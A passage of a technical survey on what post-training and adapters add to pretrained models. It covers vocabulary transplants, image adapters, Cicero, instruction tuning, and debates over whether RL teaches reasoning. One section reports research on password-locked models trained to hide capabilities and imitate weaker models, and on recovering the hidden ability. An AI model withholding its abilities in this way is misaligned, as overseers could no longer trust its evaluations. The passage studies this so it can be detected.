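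For each remaining token *t*, the algorithm describes the donor's embedding as a weighted sum of *k* shared tokens, *s₁* to *sₖ*. It then applies the same weights to the base model's embeddings of those tokens:

donor(t) ≈ α₁ donor(s₁) + … + αₖ donor(sₖ)

new(t) = α₁ base(s₁) + … + αₖ base(sₖ)

To find the weights, the method starts with the shared token that correlates most strongly with the target and subtracts that token's contribution. It then adds the token that best matches the remainder, recalculates all the weights, and repeats until it has *k* tokens. Goddard and Fernandes Neto recommend setting *k* to 64. In an example with *k* set to 8, the Chinese token for "expert" became 0.166 of "experts", 0.163 of "expert" and 0.125 of "Scientists", plus smaller amounts of Chinese tokens for words such as "teacher" and "assets". With *k* set to 32, processing about 41,000 tokens took 74 seconds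 on one GPU.

They tested the algorithm on three pairs of models and compared it with simpler methods, including one that filled the unknown embeddings with zeros. The table gives percentages for MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and XNLI.

| Base model and new vocabulary | Test | Before | Transplant | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B, given Llama 3's | MMLU | 64.5 | 62.2 | 58.5 |
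| | GSM8K | 55.9 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| | XNLI | 43.7 | 37.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3 1B, given Qwen 2.5's | MMLU | 36.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| | GSM8K | 6.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, given Mistral NeMo's | MMLU | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.7 |
| | GSM8K | 82.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| | XNLI | 43.4 | 37.7 | 35.4 |

The MMLU scores held up well, but they are weak evidence that the new embeddings worked. The Llama and Qwen vocabularies share almost all the English tokens MMLU needs, so setting the embeddings of the other tokens to zero did not lower the scores. XNLI is more informative because it covers many languages. Mistral NeMo lost 6.8 points on it with zeros, and the transplant recovered only 0.9 of those points. The method preserved most of the models' English ability but much less of their ability in other languages.

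The collapse in mathematics came from a mismatch in how the models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 groups digits in threes, so "1234" becomes "123" and "4", while Mistral NeMo and Qwen use one token per digit. Goddard and Fernandes Neto suspected that the algorithm could not build good embeddings for number tokens that had no counterpart. To check, they paired Mistral NeMo with Qwen, which splits numbers the same way, and the GSM8K score fell by only 4.6 points.

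Their explanation fits Mistral NeMo, which needed about 1,100 embeddings for two- and three-digit numbers. It fits the small Llama model less well, because that model already had tokens for all ten digits. The transplant could copy their embeddings exactly, but the model's score still fell from 6.8% to 1.4%. The layers had learned arithmetic on groups of digits and probably could not do it one digit at a time. A correct component can therefore still fail if the rest of the system was trained on a different format.

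### What is immediate and what takes training

Other evidence suggests that large vocabulary changes need long further training. In two 2024 studies cited by Purason and colleagues, Dagan and colleagues found that a model whose tokenizer had changed substantially needed extensive training to avoid losing performance, and Tejaswi and colleagues found that larger vocabulary extensions needed longer training.

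Li and colleagues show both the immediate and the gradual effects of changing a model's vocabulary. They gave Pythia models Gemma's vocabulary, which has 256,000 tokens instead of 50,000, and tested them in 15 languages. Text took 47.6% fewer tokens on average, so the same context window could hold nearly twice as much. The reduction ranged from 2.1% for English to 65.3% for Tamil. It depended only on the tokenizer, so it was complete before any training began.

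At first, however, the model's predictions became much worse. In the version with 1 billion weights, average perplexity rose from 7.0 to 78.4 with matched embeddings, and to about 200 with embeddings from the hypernetwork. Perplexity is normally a score per token, so Li and colleagues adjusted these scores for the different vocabularies. They then trained the embeddings for 500 steps and the whole model for another 500, on about 2 billion tokens of text in total. By the end, perplexity had fallen to 5.7 with matched embeddings and 7.6 with the hypernetwork's.

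The final average of 5.7 is better than the original model's, but the new vocabulary may not account for all of the improvement, because the original model did not receive the same additional training on multilingual text. English got worse despite the better average, with perplexity rising from 13.1 to 14.6.

These results conflict less with the training-free transplants than they seem to. A transplant can look almost perfect on English tests because the tokens those tests depend on have not changed. Li and colleagues tested their model on text in many languages, where most of the useful tokens were new, and found that it needed training before it could predict that text well. That training took 2 billion tokens, a small fraction of what training a model from scratch requires, which suggests that most of what the model needed was already in its layers.

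### What a vocabulary cannot supply

New embeddings do not change how the frozen layers combine words, which hurts performance on some tasks more than others. When Artetxe and colleagues placed small trainable modules between the frozen layers, the average score on XQuAD, which tests finding an answer in a paragraph, rose from 57.8 to 66.8, close to that of the best jointly trained model. The modules did not improve the score on XNLI. XQuAD probably depends more on sentence structure, which the modules could help the model process.

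A single test can be misleading about how well a model handles a new language. When Artetxe and colleagues gave each language its own position embeddings, which represent where a token stands in the text, the model scored a respectable 66.0 in Turkish and 61.1 in Hindi on XNLI, but only 16.2 and 19.3 on XQuAD.

Artetxe and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, giving English embeddings to models trained on other languages. These models were about as good as an English one at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. But when choosing the sentence whose verb agreed with its subject, they averaged 63.1%, compared with 86.5% for the English model and 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that grammar is harder to transfer than meaning.

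One of their results complicates that conclusion. When they froze a model trained on English and gave it newly learned *English* embeddings, it scored only 58.2% on the agreement test. Differences between languages cannot explain that loss, so learning new embeddings for frozen layers may itself lose grammatical detail, at least with the 3 million sentences used here.

A new vocabulary also adds few facts to a model. If the model's layers learned only from English text, Odia embeddings may let it express in Odia what that text contained, but they will add little about subjects that only Odia writers discuss. To learn about those subjects, the model needs training on Odia text, probably in its layers as well as its embeddings. If the model could only continue a text in English, it will also only continue a text in Odia until instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests.

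## Connecting a language model to cameras, robots and game engines

A language model can store an embedding for every token in its vocabulary, but not for every possible photograph. To make it work with pictures, developers therefore use an adapter, which calculates new embeddings for each image. An image encoder, a network trained on pictures, first turns the image into one or more vectors (lists of numbers). The adapter converts these into vectors of the length the language model uses for its tokens. The software then puts them in front of the text, where the embeddings of earlier words would normally go.

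The model's layers process these vectors just like words, although they need not match any word in the vocabulary. In the simplest adapter, the conversion is one matrix multiplication:

eᵢ = W vᵢ, for i = 1, …, k

Here *vᵢ* is one of the *k* vectors from the encoder, *eᵢ* is the resulting embedding, and *W* is a table of numbers that training sets. If the encoder's vectors have 3,072 numbers and the language model's have 4,096, the adapter contains

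3,072 × 4,096 = 12,582,912 numbers

That is about 0.2% of a language model with 6 billion weights, and roughly half of what the Dutch GPT-2 needed for its new vocabulary.

### Training an encoder through a frozen language model

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, called Frozen. The researchers took a language model with 7 billion weights, trained only on text, and kept all its weights fixed. They trained an image encoder from scratch on about three million captioned pictures. The encoder turned each picture into two embeddings, which the language model used to predict the caption. Prediction errors were passed back through the frozen layers to adjust the encoder.

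The researchers tested Frozen on questions about photographs, although it had trained only on captions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained zero, one or four worked examples.

| System | No examples | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| The same, trained with blacked-out pictures | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| Language model also trained on the captions | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
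| Whole system trained from scratch | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of Frozen's score came from guessing answers from the question alone. The pictures added only 3.3 points with no examples and 4.9 points with four. A specialised system trained on the same kind of questions scored 73.8. Still, the version trained from scratch got nothing right, so the captions alone had not taught question answering. That ability came from the language model's earlier training on text.

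Frozen also did better with a stronger language model, as the product model predicts. On questions that required outside knowledge, it got 12.6% right with four examples, while a version built on a weaker language model with 400 million weights got 6.6%. The captions could not have supplied facts about named people, because the dataset replaced proper names with general words such as "person". When Frozen received a picture of an airplane and answered that the Wright brothers invented it, that fact came from the text used to train its language model. The researchers selected this example, though, and they needed about five attempts to get good samples.

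### Joining two finished networks

Frozen's encoder learned while connected to the language model, so training could fit one to the other. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, set a harder test. They froze both a language model, the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, and an image encoder that somebody had already trained. Then they trained only the matrix *W*, for 15,000 steps on captioned pictures. They compared three encoders whose training had involved different amounts of language:

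- BEIT had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, with no labels at all.
- NFRN50 had learned to sort pictures into named categories.
- CLIP had learned to match pictures with full captions.

The caption score in the table, CIDEr-D, rewards informative words that people also used for the same picture.

| Encoder | Caption score | Named the right animal | Questions, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
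| NFRN50 with random weights | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NFRN50 | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |

Training a single matrix was enough to produce good captions. When Merullo and colleagues also trained CLIP and the language model, the caption score was 38.7, lower than with both frozen. The question-answering results were much weaker. GPT-J answered 37.0% of questions correctly without a picture. Adding CLIP raised that by about three points, and adding BEIT lowered it.

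Training with language mattered because it affected how the encoders arranged their output. Training on labels groups pictures of the same animal together, away from pictures of other animals. BEIT had no such labels, and its output grouped animals more by visible features, such as flippers or a watery background. A matrix can rotate or stretch that arrangement, but it cannot separate two kinds of animal that the encoder has mixed together. Consistent with this explanation, when BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was usually a close relative of the right one, about as close as in CLIP's mistakes.

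Merullo and colleagues could not rule out every other difference between the encoders, which also varied in design and in how many vectors they produced per picture. Their best evidence therefore comes from comparing BEIT before and after further training to sort pictures into categories. This training used category labels but no sentences, and it raised BEIT's caption score from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's.

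### Whether separately trained networks agree

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on one shared representation of the world as they become more capable. If it is right, adapters should become easier to train as models improve.

Their main measure uses a collection of captioned pictures. For each item, an image network finds the *k* most similar pictures and a language model finds the *k* most similar captions:

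agreement = (number of items on both lists) / k

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and set *k* to 10. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports their view and reports that the shared structure reflects subtle distinctions in human judgments. But *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) argues that most of the evidence is observational and coarse.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested that objection by enlarging the collection. Agreement between image networks and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million, while agreement between networks trained on the same kind of data held steady. The closest match to a photograph of a car in a small collection may be any other car, but in a large one the image network can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the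 same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details differently. BEIT's near misses with animals look like another example of this.

They also found that newer, stronger language models no longer agreed better with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced this to poor captions. When the captions were clean and detailed, agreement rose with MMLU scores across 21 language models (a correlation of 0.66). The best agreement scores were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks trained on the same kind of data. However, this study also used samples of 1,024 pictures, so it does not show that the agreement extends to fine detail.

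Another way to test compatibility is to move something from one model to another and see whether it still works. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to output that word. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from a text-only Llama model to Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images. A rotation cannot stretch or skew, so it has less freedom than Merullo's matrix. They then subtracted the Llama direction for "dog" from the one for "elephant", two words left out of the fitting, and rotated the result into Qwen3-VL. When they added it to the vectors for a photograph of a dog, the model answered "elephant".

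The method also worked on image classifiers that had never trained on text. But these classifiers had learned 1,000 categories that people had named, so they could have picked up some of the structure of language from the labels, as with NFRN50.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which separately trained models must learn the same representation up to a rotation. Both kinds of data must depict the same world, and the examples paired during training must relate the same states of it. The paper uses this result to suggest why language models' representations only partly match those of vision models.

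### Giving a game planner a language channel

An adapter passes vectors between networks. Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for playing the board game Diplomacy, passed planned moves instead of vectors. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private and then all move at once. A unit can support another player's unit, so players spend much of the negotiation arranging help.

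Meta already had a strong planner for the version of Diplomacy without messages. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, entered two versions of the planner in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. The two versions had the highest average scores among all participants who played more than two games. But more practice against itself would not have taught such a planner to negotiate with people, because nothing leads an agent to use English if it learns to communicate only with copies of itself.

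The language therefore had to come from human players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, took a language model with 2.7 billion weights and trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. They connected it to the planner through *intents*, which are lists of moves for Cicero and for the player receiving the message. A separate model estimated the intent behind each human message in the training data, so that the language model could learn to write messages that fitted a given plan. During a game, the system worked in a loop:

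1. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations.
2. It chose a move for Cicero, and a useful move that the other player might plausibly agree to.
3. The language model wrote a message to fit those moves.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.
5. When a reply arrived, the planner ran again.

Replies affected the plan through a formula for predicting other players. The planner assumed that each player *i* would choose a policy πᵢ, meaning a set of probabilities for possible moves, to maximise

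Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The first term is the player's expected result, given everyone else's policies π₋ᵢ. The policy τᵢ is what a human would probably do after that conversation. *D* measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and λ sets how much the departure counts. If England promised to withdraw a fleet, τ made a withdrawal more likely, but the first term still allowed for England breaking the promise if it would gain from that.

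Expert players checked messages from 126 game situations. When the language model was given intents, 93% of its messages were consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when it had only the state of the game and the conversation, and 76% when it had only the conversation. Cicero then played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

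Without language, Cicero could not have proposed a joint attack, asked for support or answered an offer. It could only have hinted at deals through its moves. In one example, it was fighting England and suggested that they both stop, and it pulled back its fleet or not depending on England's answer.

It is less clear how much the language helped Cicero win. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. In 24 further games that included human players, Cicero won 20, but 10.9% of its attempts to persuade a person succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's attempts to persuade each other.

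Those results suggest that the wins came mostly from the planner. But copies of one program may coordinate fairly well without talking because they plan in the same way, while people who get no reply may ally with someone else. A better test would have silent and talking versions play against people who negotiate.

### The Figure 01 demonstration

On 13 March 2024, the robotics company Figure posted a video of its humanoid robot, Figure 01, talking with a person, handing over an apple and describing what it was doing. According to New Atlas, an OpenAI model processed speech and camera images, while Figure's own networks turned the results into movements. The Decoder reported Figure's statement that the robot had learned all its actions, that nobody was controlling it remotely and that the video ran at normal speed.

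The video is a company demonstration, and Live Science's *AI-powered humanoid robot can serve you food, stack the dishes* treats it as an advance only if everything works as claimed. If it does, the robot held a short conversation while handling objects at least once. The video does not show how many attempts that took, how often the robot fails, or what it does with unfamiliar objects and requests. There is also no measurement of the same robot without OpenAI's model, so the video does not show how large the jump was. Speech may have made the robot seem more capable than it was, because a silent robot handing over the same apple would have been much less striking. Google had already shown robots that used language and image models to plan and act, though they talked less.

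### Fast connections between parts that took years

O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*, reported the deal between OpenAI and Figure on 1 March, twelve days before the video. Their engineers may have started work earlier, and both companies brought parts that had taken much longer to build. Figure was nearly two years old, and its founders had worked at companies including Boston Dynamics, Tesla and Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat.

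The public record is longer for Diplomacy, where researchers had been building deep-learning players since at least 2019, three years before Cicero. An earlier Meta planner that learned entirely from games against itself was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the full game with players unlike itself. The team had to make the planner's behaviour more human before language could help it much. Connecting the planner to a language model was also a large project, because the team had to label millions of messages with intents and build the filters.

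Merullo's adapter was much quicker to make because both networks already existed and their representations were similar enough for a matrix to connect them. However, an adapter can be quick to train and still work poorly. BEIT's took the same 15,000 steps as CLIP's, but its captions named the right animal only 13% of the time.

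## How a text predictor becomes able to hold a conversation

A base model can read a question without any adapter but often fails to answer it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion weights. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. When they showed it code and asked what one of the lists was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options without picking one. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 does answer the code question roughly half the time.

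GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, where a question may belong to an exam or a list of writing exercises. It could therefore follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models commonly repeat the question, invent further questions, add background information, or answer incoherently or unhelpfully.

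### Training a model to answer

Instruction tuning changes which continuation is most likely. Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to predict each reply from its prompt. A special marker ends each reply, so the model also learns when to stop. The model is still trained to predict one token at a time, as before, but on text in which an answer always follows a request.

OpenAI added two further steps when it made InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3:

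1. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to prompts, some their own and some from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 of these prompts and replies.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies written by the models. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their rankings.
3. The tuned model wrote replies to about 31,000 customer prompts. Reinforcement learning adjusted its weights so that its replies scored higher with the reward model.

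The reward model gives a score *r(x, y)* to reply *y* for prompt *x*. For each pair in which a contractor preferred *y₁* to *y₂*, its training reduces

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The value of σ is the estimated probability that a contractor would prefer the first reply. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

Too much training against this score can produce text that the reward model rates highly but people dislike. In the third step, OpenAI therefore maximised the average of

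r(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))

Here *p₀* is the probability that the model from the first step gave to the reply, and *p* is the probability after further training. The second term, scaled by β, penalizes drifting away from the earlier model. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text.

Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples, so a good prompt could provide part of the same improvement. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

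The tuning took much less computation than the original training. For the largest model, the first step took about 0.1% as much as training GPT-3, and the final InstructGPT model took 1.6%.

More than 96% of the tuning data was in English, but InstructGPT could also write a story in French about a frog. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, though it needed more careful prompting. InstructGPT had evidently learned from the tuning a general habit of answering, which extended to requests the contractors had hardly covered.

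These preferences do not show that the small model knew more than the large one. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several tests of reading comprehension and translation when the original training text was left out. InstructGPT also learned to answer some questions that it should have challenged. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

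### ChatGPT and the jump in public use

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it had more than a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

The change in the underlying model was much smaller. OpenAI called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and trained it in nearly the same way, with conversations added to the examples. It started from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training earlier that year. OpenAI's customers could already use instruction-tuned models through its programming interface, and Ouyang and colleagues classified 8.4% of the prompts in one of their datasets as chat. The ChatGPT website made this kind of model available to people who couldn't program and kept the conversation history so they could ask follow-up questions.

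ChatGPT's growth is poor evidence of how much the model had improved, because user numbers also depend on price, publicity and ease of use. The count also started at zero, so nobody can express the jump in years of earlier progress, as with the first Xootr scooter. Ouyang and colleagues had published their results in March, so dating the advance by the public reaction in November would put it about eight months late.

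### Evidence that the base model could already answer

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the main training run on text, while later tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a few examples should be enough for the tuning.

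"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, in 65%.

None of the 1,000 training examples contained a conversation with several turns, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 sample dialogues, and the new model failed on only 1 of 46 turns. The test was small, but 30 dialogues could hardly have taught a model to follow a conversation from scratch.

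Lin and colleagues did no training. Instead, they put a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all, before each question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

| Model | Base model, simple prompt | Base model, three examples | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
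| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Part of the rise came from safety, where the small Llama model's score went from 1.57 to 4.29, but its helpfulness score also rose, from 3.05 to 4.22. The weights did not change, so the prompt revealed abilities the model already had.

Lin and colleagues studied what tuning changes by having a tuned Llama 2 write replies to 1,000 prompts. At each position, they checked which token the base model would have chosen after the same text. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", or parts of refusals.

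This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model was always given the tuned model's reply so far. Once a reply has begun "Thank you for asking! The", the base model also goes on to answer. Without that opening, it might have started with another question. The comparison still explains how a small change can have such a large effect. If the first few tokens make the text look like an answer, the rest of the answer becomes a likely continuation.

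In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on the replies in the LIMA data with the prompts removed, so it never saw which request each reply answered. A language model then compared its answers with those of a normally tuned model. The model trained on replies alone won 43% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won only 2.4% of its comparisons.

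The researchers suspected that the base model could already match requests with replies. They checked how often it gave the correct reply to a request a higher probability than a reply to some other request. It did so 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. The base model failed to write helpful replies because it gave them all too low a probability.

The model didn't even need examples of the right kind of reply. A model that Hewitt and colleagues tuned only to write poems from titles could also write recipes and biographies, and it won about 23% of its comparisons. One tuned on chess games won only 2.1%, so not every kind of tuning works. A model given three handwritten rules instead of tuning won 24.4%. The rules made it more likely to stop as its reply grew longer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words.

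Some developers now include instruction data in pretraining, which would make these results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiment with OLMo, a model whose developers had not deliberately included such data. The model trained on replies alone again won about 44% of comparisons.

### Gains that continue with more examples

Most of this evidence comes from people or language models choosing the reply they prefer, and the reply they prefer can be wrong. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tuned one copy of Llama 3 on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On the GSM8K mathematics test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%.

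Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from 100 to as many as 10,000. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant *b* depends on the model and the task. If it were 4, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by only about 1.19, so every further gain would need many more examples.

They then sorted the wrong answers by type, with GPT-4o's help. Formatting mistakes mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling up to the full 7,500 mathematics examples. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Lin and colleagues had themselves noted that coding and mathematics might still require tuning.

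However, slow improvement does not prove that the examples taught something new. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' 545-byte program was much too small to contain the mathematics it brought out of Olmo3-32B, so training on thousands of examples may just be an inefficient way to reveal abilities a model already has. But a short program might not work as well on Llama 3.

Arbitrary facts give a clearer test, because a model cannot deduce them. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 800 medical terms and their catalogue numbers, such as HP:0001251 for "ataxia". Before training, they asked the model for each number 50 times, using random token sampling. They counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right.

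At first, the model's most likely answer was right for only 2.8% of the terms. After 20 passes through the data, it had learned 71.9% of them. Facts already latent in the model took 2.9 passes to learn on average, and the others took 11.4. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the others.

The model may have known some of the facts in the second group too weakly to produce them in 50 attempts. But it probably did not know most of them until tuning taught it the answers, which were in the training data. In a similar test with another catalogue, learning the answer format did not supply the missing facts. After training on 400 terms, the model correctly answered only 5.8% of the terms that it had not trained on and had previously got wrong.

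### Recovering an ability that researchers had hidden

A fast gain from tuning would be easier to interpret if we knew how fast a model recovers an ability it certainly has. To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained a capable model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

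On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. The multiple-choice test MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because long answers are more informative and harder to memorise. A choice between four options carries at most two bits of information, while a page of working shows the model in detail what kind of answer to give.

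Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the rest, and when the researchers had locked a model on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped with the other. But when a weaker model supplied the demonstrations, the locked model did better than the weaker model and yet often stayed well below its own hidden ability, however many demonstrations it received.

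Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without providing demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, where the locked model still got some answers right. It worked worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces, so it can fail to recover an ability the model has.

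These results fit the evidence from LIMA's 30 dialogues, but hidden abilities in ordinary models may be harder to recover. The researchers had trained their models to excel at each task before locking them, which probably made the abilities easier to recover. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as those locked afterwards. The MMLU result also means that needing hundreds of examples is not good evidence that an ability was absent.

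### Whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Training rewards the model when a program confirms that its final answer is right or that its code passes tests. Researchers have disputed whether this creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

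The Interconnects newsletter post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues for the second view. It compares a base model to a Formula 1 car, which a good team can make much faster during a season without a new chassis or engine. It also notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat supervised training on millions of worked solutions, which is easiest to explain if the model already had most of what it needed. But the post also says that post-training changes more than style and can teach new skills, though it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

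Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three. Their expected scores are:

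| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far better at one attempt, but the base model can reach more of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. The base models also gave reasonably high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that the training had made correct reasoning more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning.

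Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern in mathematics, where a wrong method sometimes gives the right number. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning, and on a harder competition test, 5 of 6 did. Guessing is even less likely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

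Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. Distilled models could solve problems that their base models could not solve even with many attempts. This makes sense because the stronger model's solutions can contain methods that the weaker one would never produce itself, and that a reward therefore could not strengthen.

The main reply has been that the reinforcement learning in these experiments was too short or too narrow. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. In the 2025 ProRL project, Nvidia researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of problems. They reported that it beat its starting model even when both had many attempts, including on some tasks where the starting model had never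 succeeded.

If that result holds generally, Yue's finding reflects a particular amount and kind of training rather than a limit on the method. But a model can fail every attempt in a test and still be able to solve the problem. If its chance of success were one in a thousand per attempt, it would fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time. Training could also build a new skill in stages by rewarding simple uses of it first, and whether the model already had the skill would then depend partly on what counts as having it.

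The evidence from 2026 supports both sides. The tiny updates in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* strongly suggest that large models already had most of what they needed to solve the problems tested. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, who used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, show that post-training can also add information a model lacked. How much post-training adds therefore depends on the task and the kind of training.

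For users, whether training reveals an existing ability or teaches a new one can matter less than how reliable the model is. One correct solution among 100 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps, because the chances of getting each step right are multiplied together. So training that only made existing reasoning more reliable could still cause a large jump in performance on long tasks.

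## Sudden jumps within a training run

In most of the cases described so far, developers added the missing part on purpose. A model can also acquire one during pretraining, as its weights adjust to the text. Its performance on a task may then jump from one saved copy to the next, although nobody changed the model's design, the data or the training method. Researchers have traced several of these jumps to attention patterns, which determine where in the text a model gets its information.

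Each attention layer contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel. For every token, a head scores the tokens up to that point and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then mixes information from those positions according to their shares. For token *i*, the calculation is

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₖ)

outputᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here *sᵢⱼ* is the score for position *j*, *aᵢⱼ* is its share of the attention, and *vⱼ* is the information the head takes from it. The table of shares is the head's attention pattern. A head that has not yet learned a useful pattern may spread its attention almost evenly, so its output is close to an average of everything in the text.

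### Two heads that copy a repeated pattern

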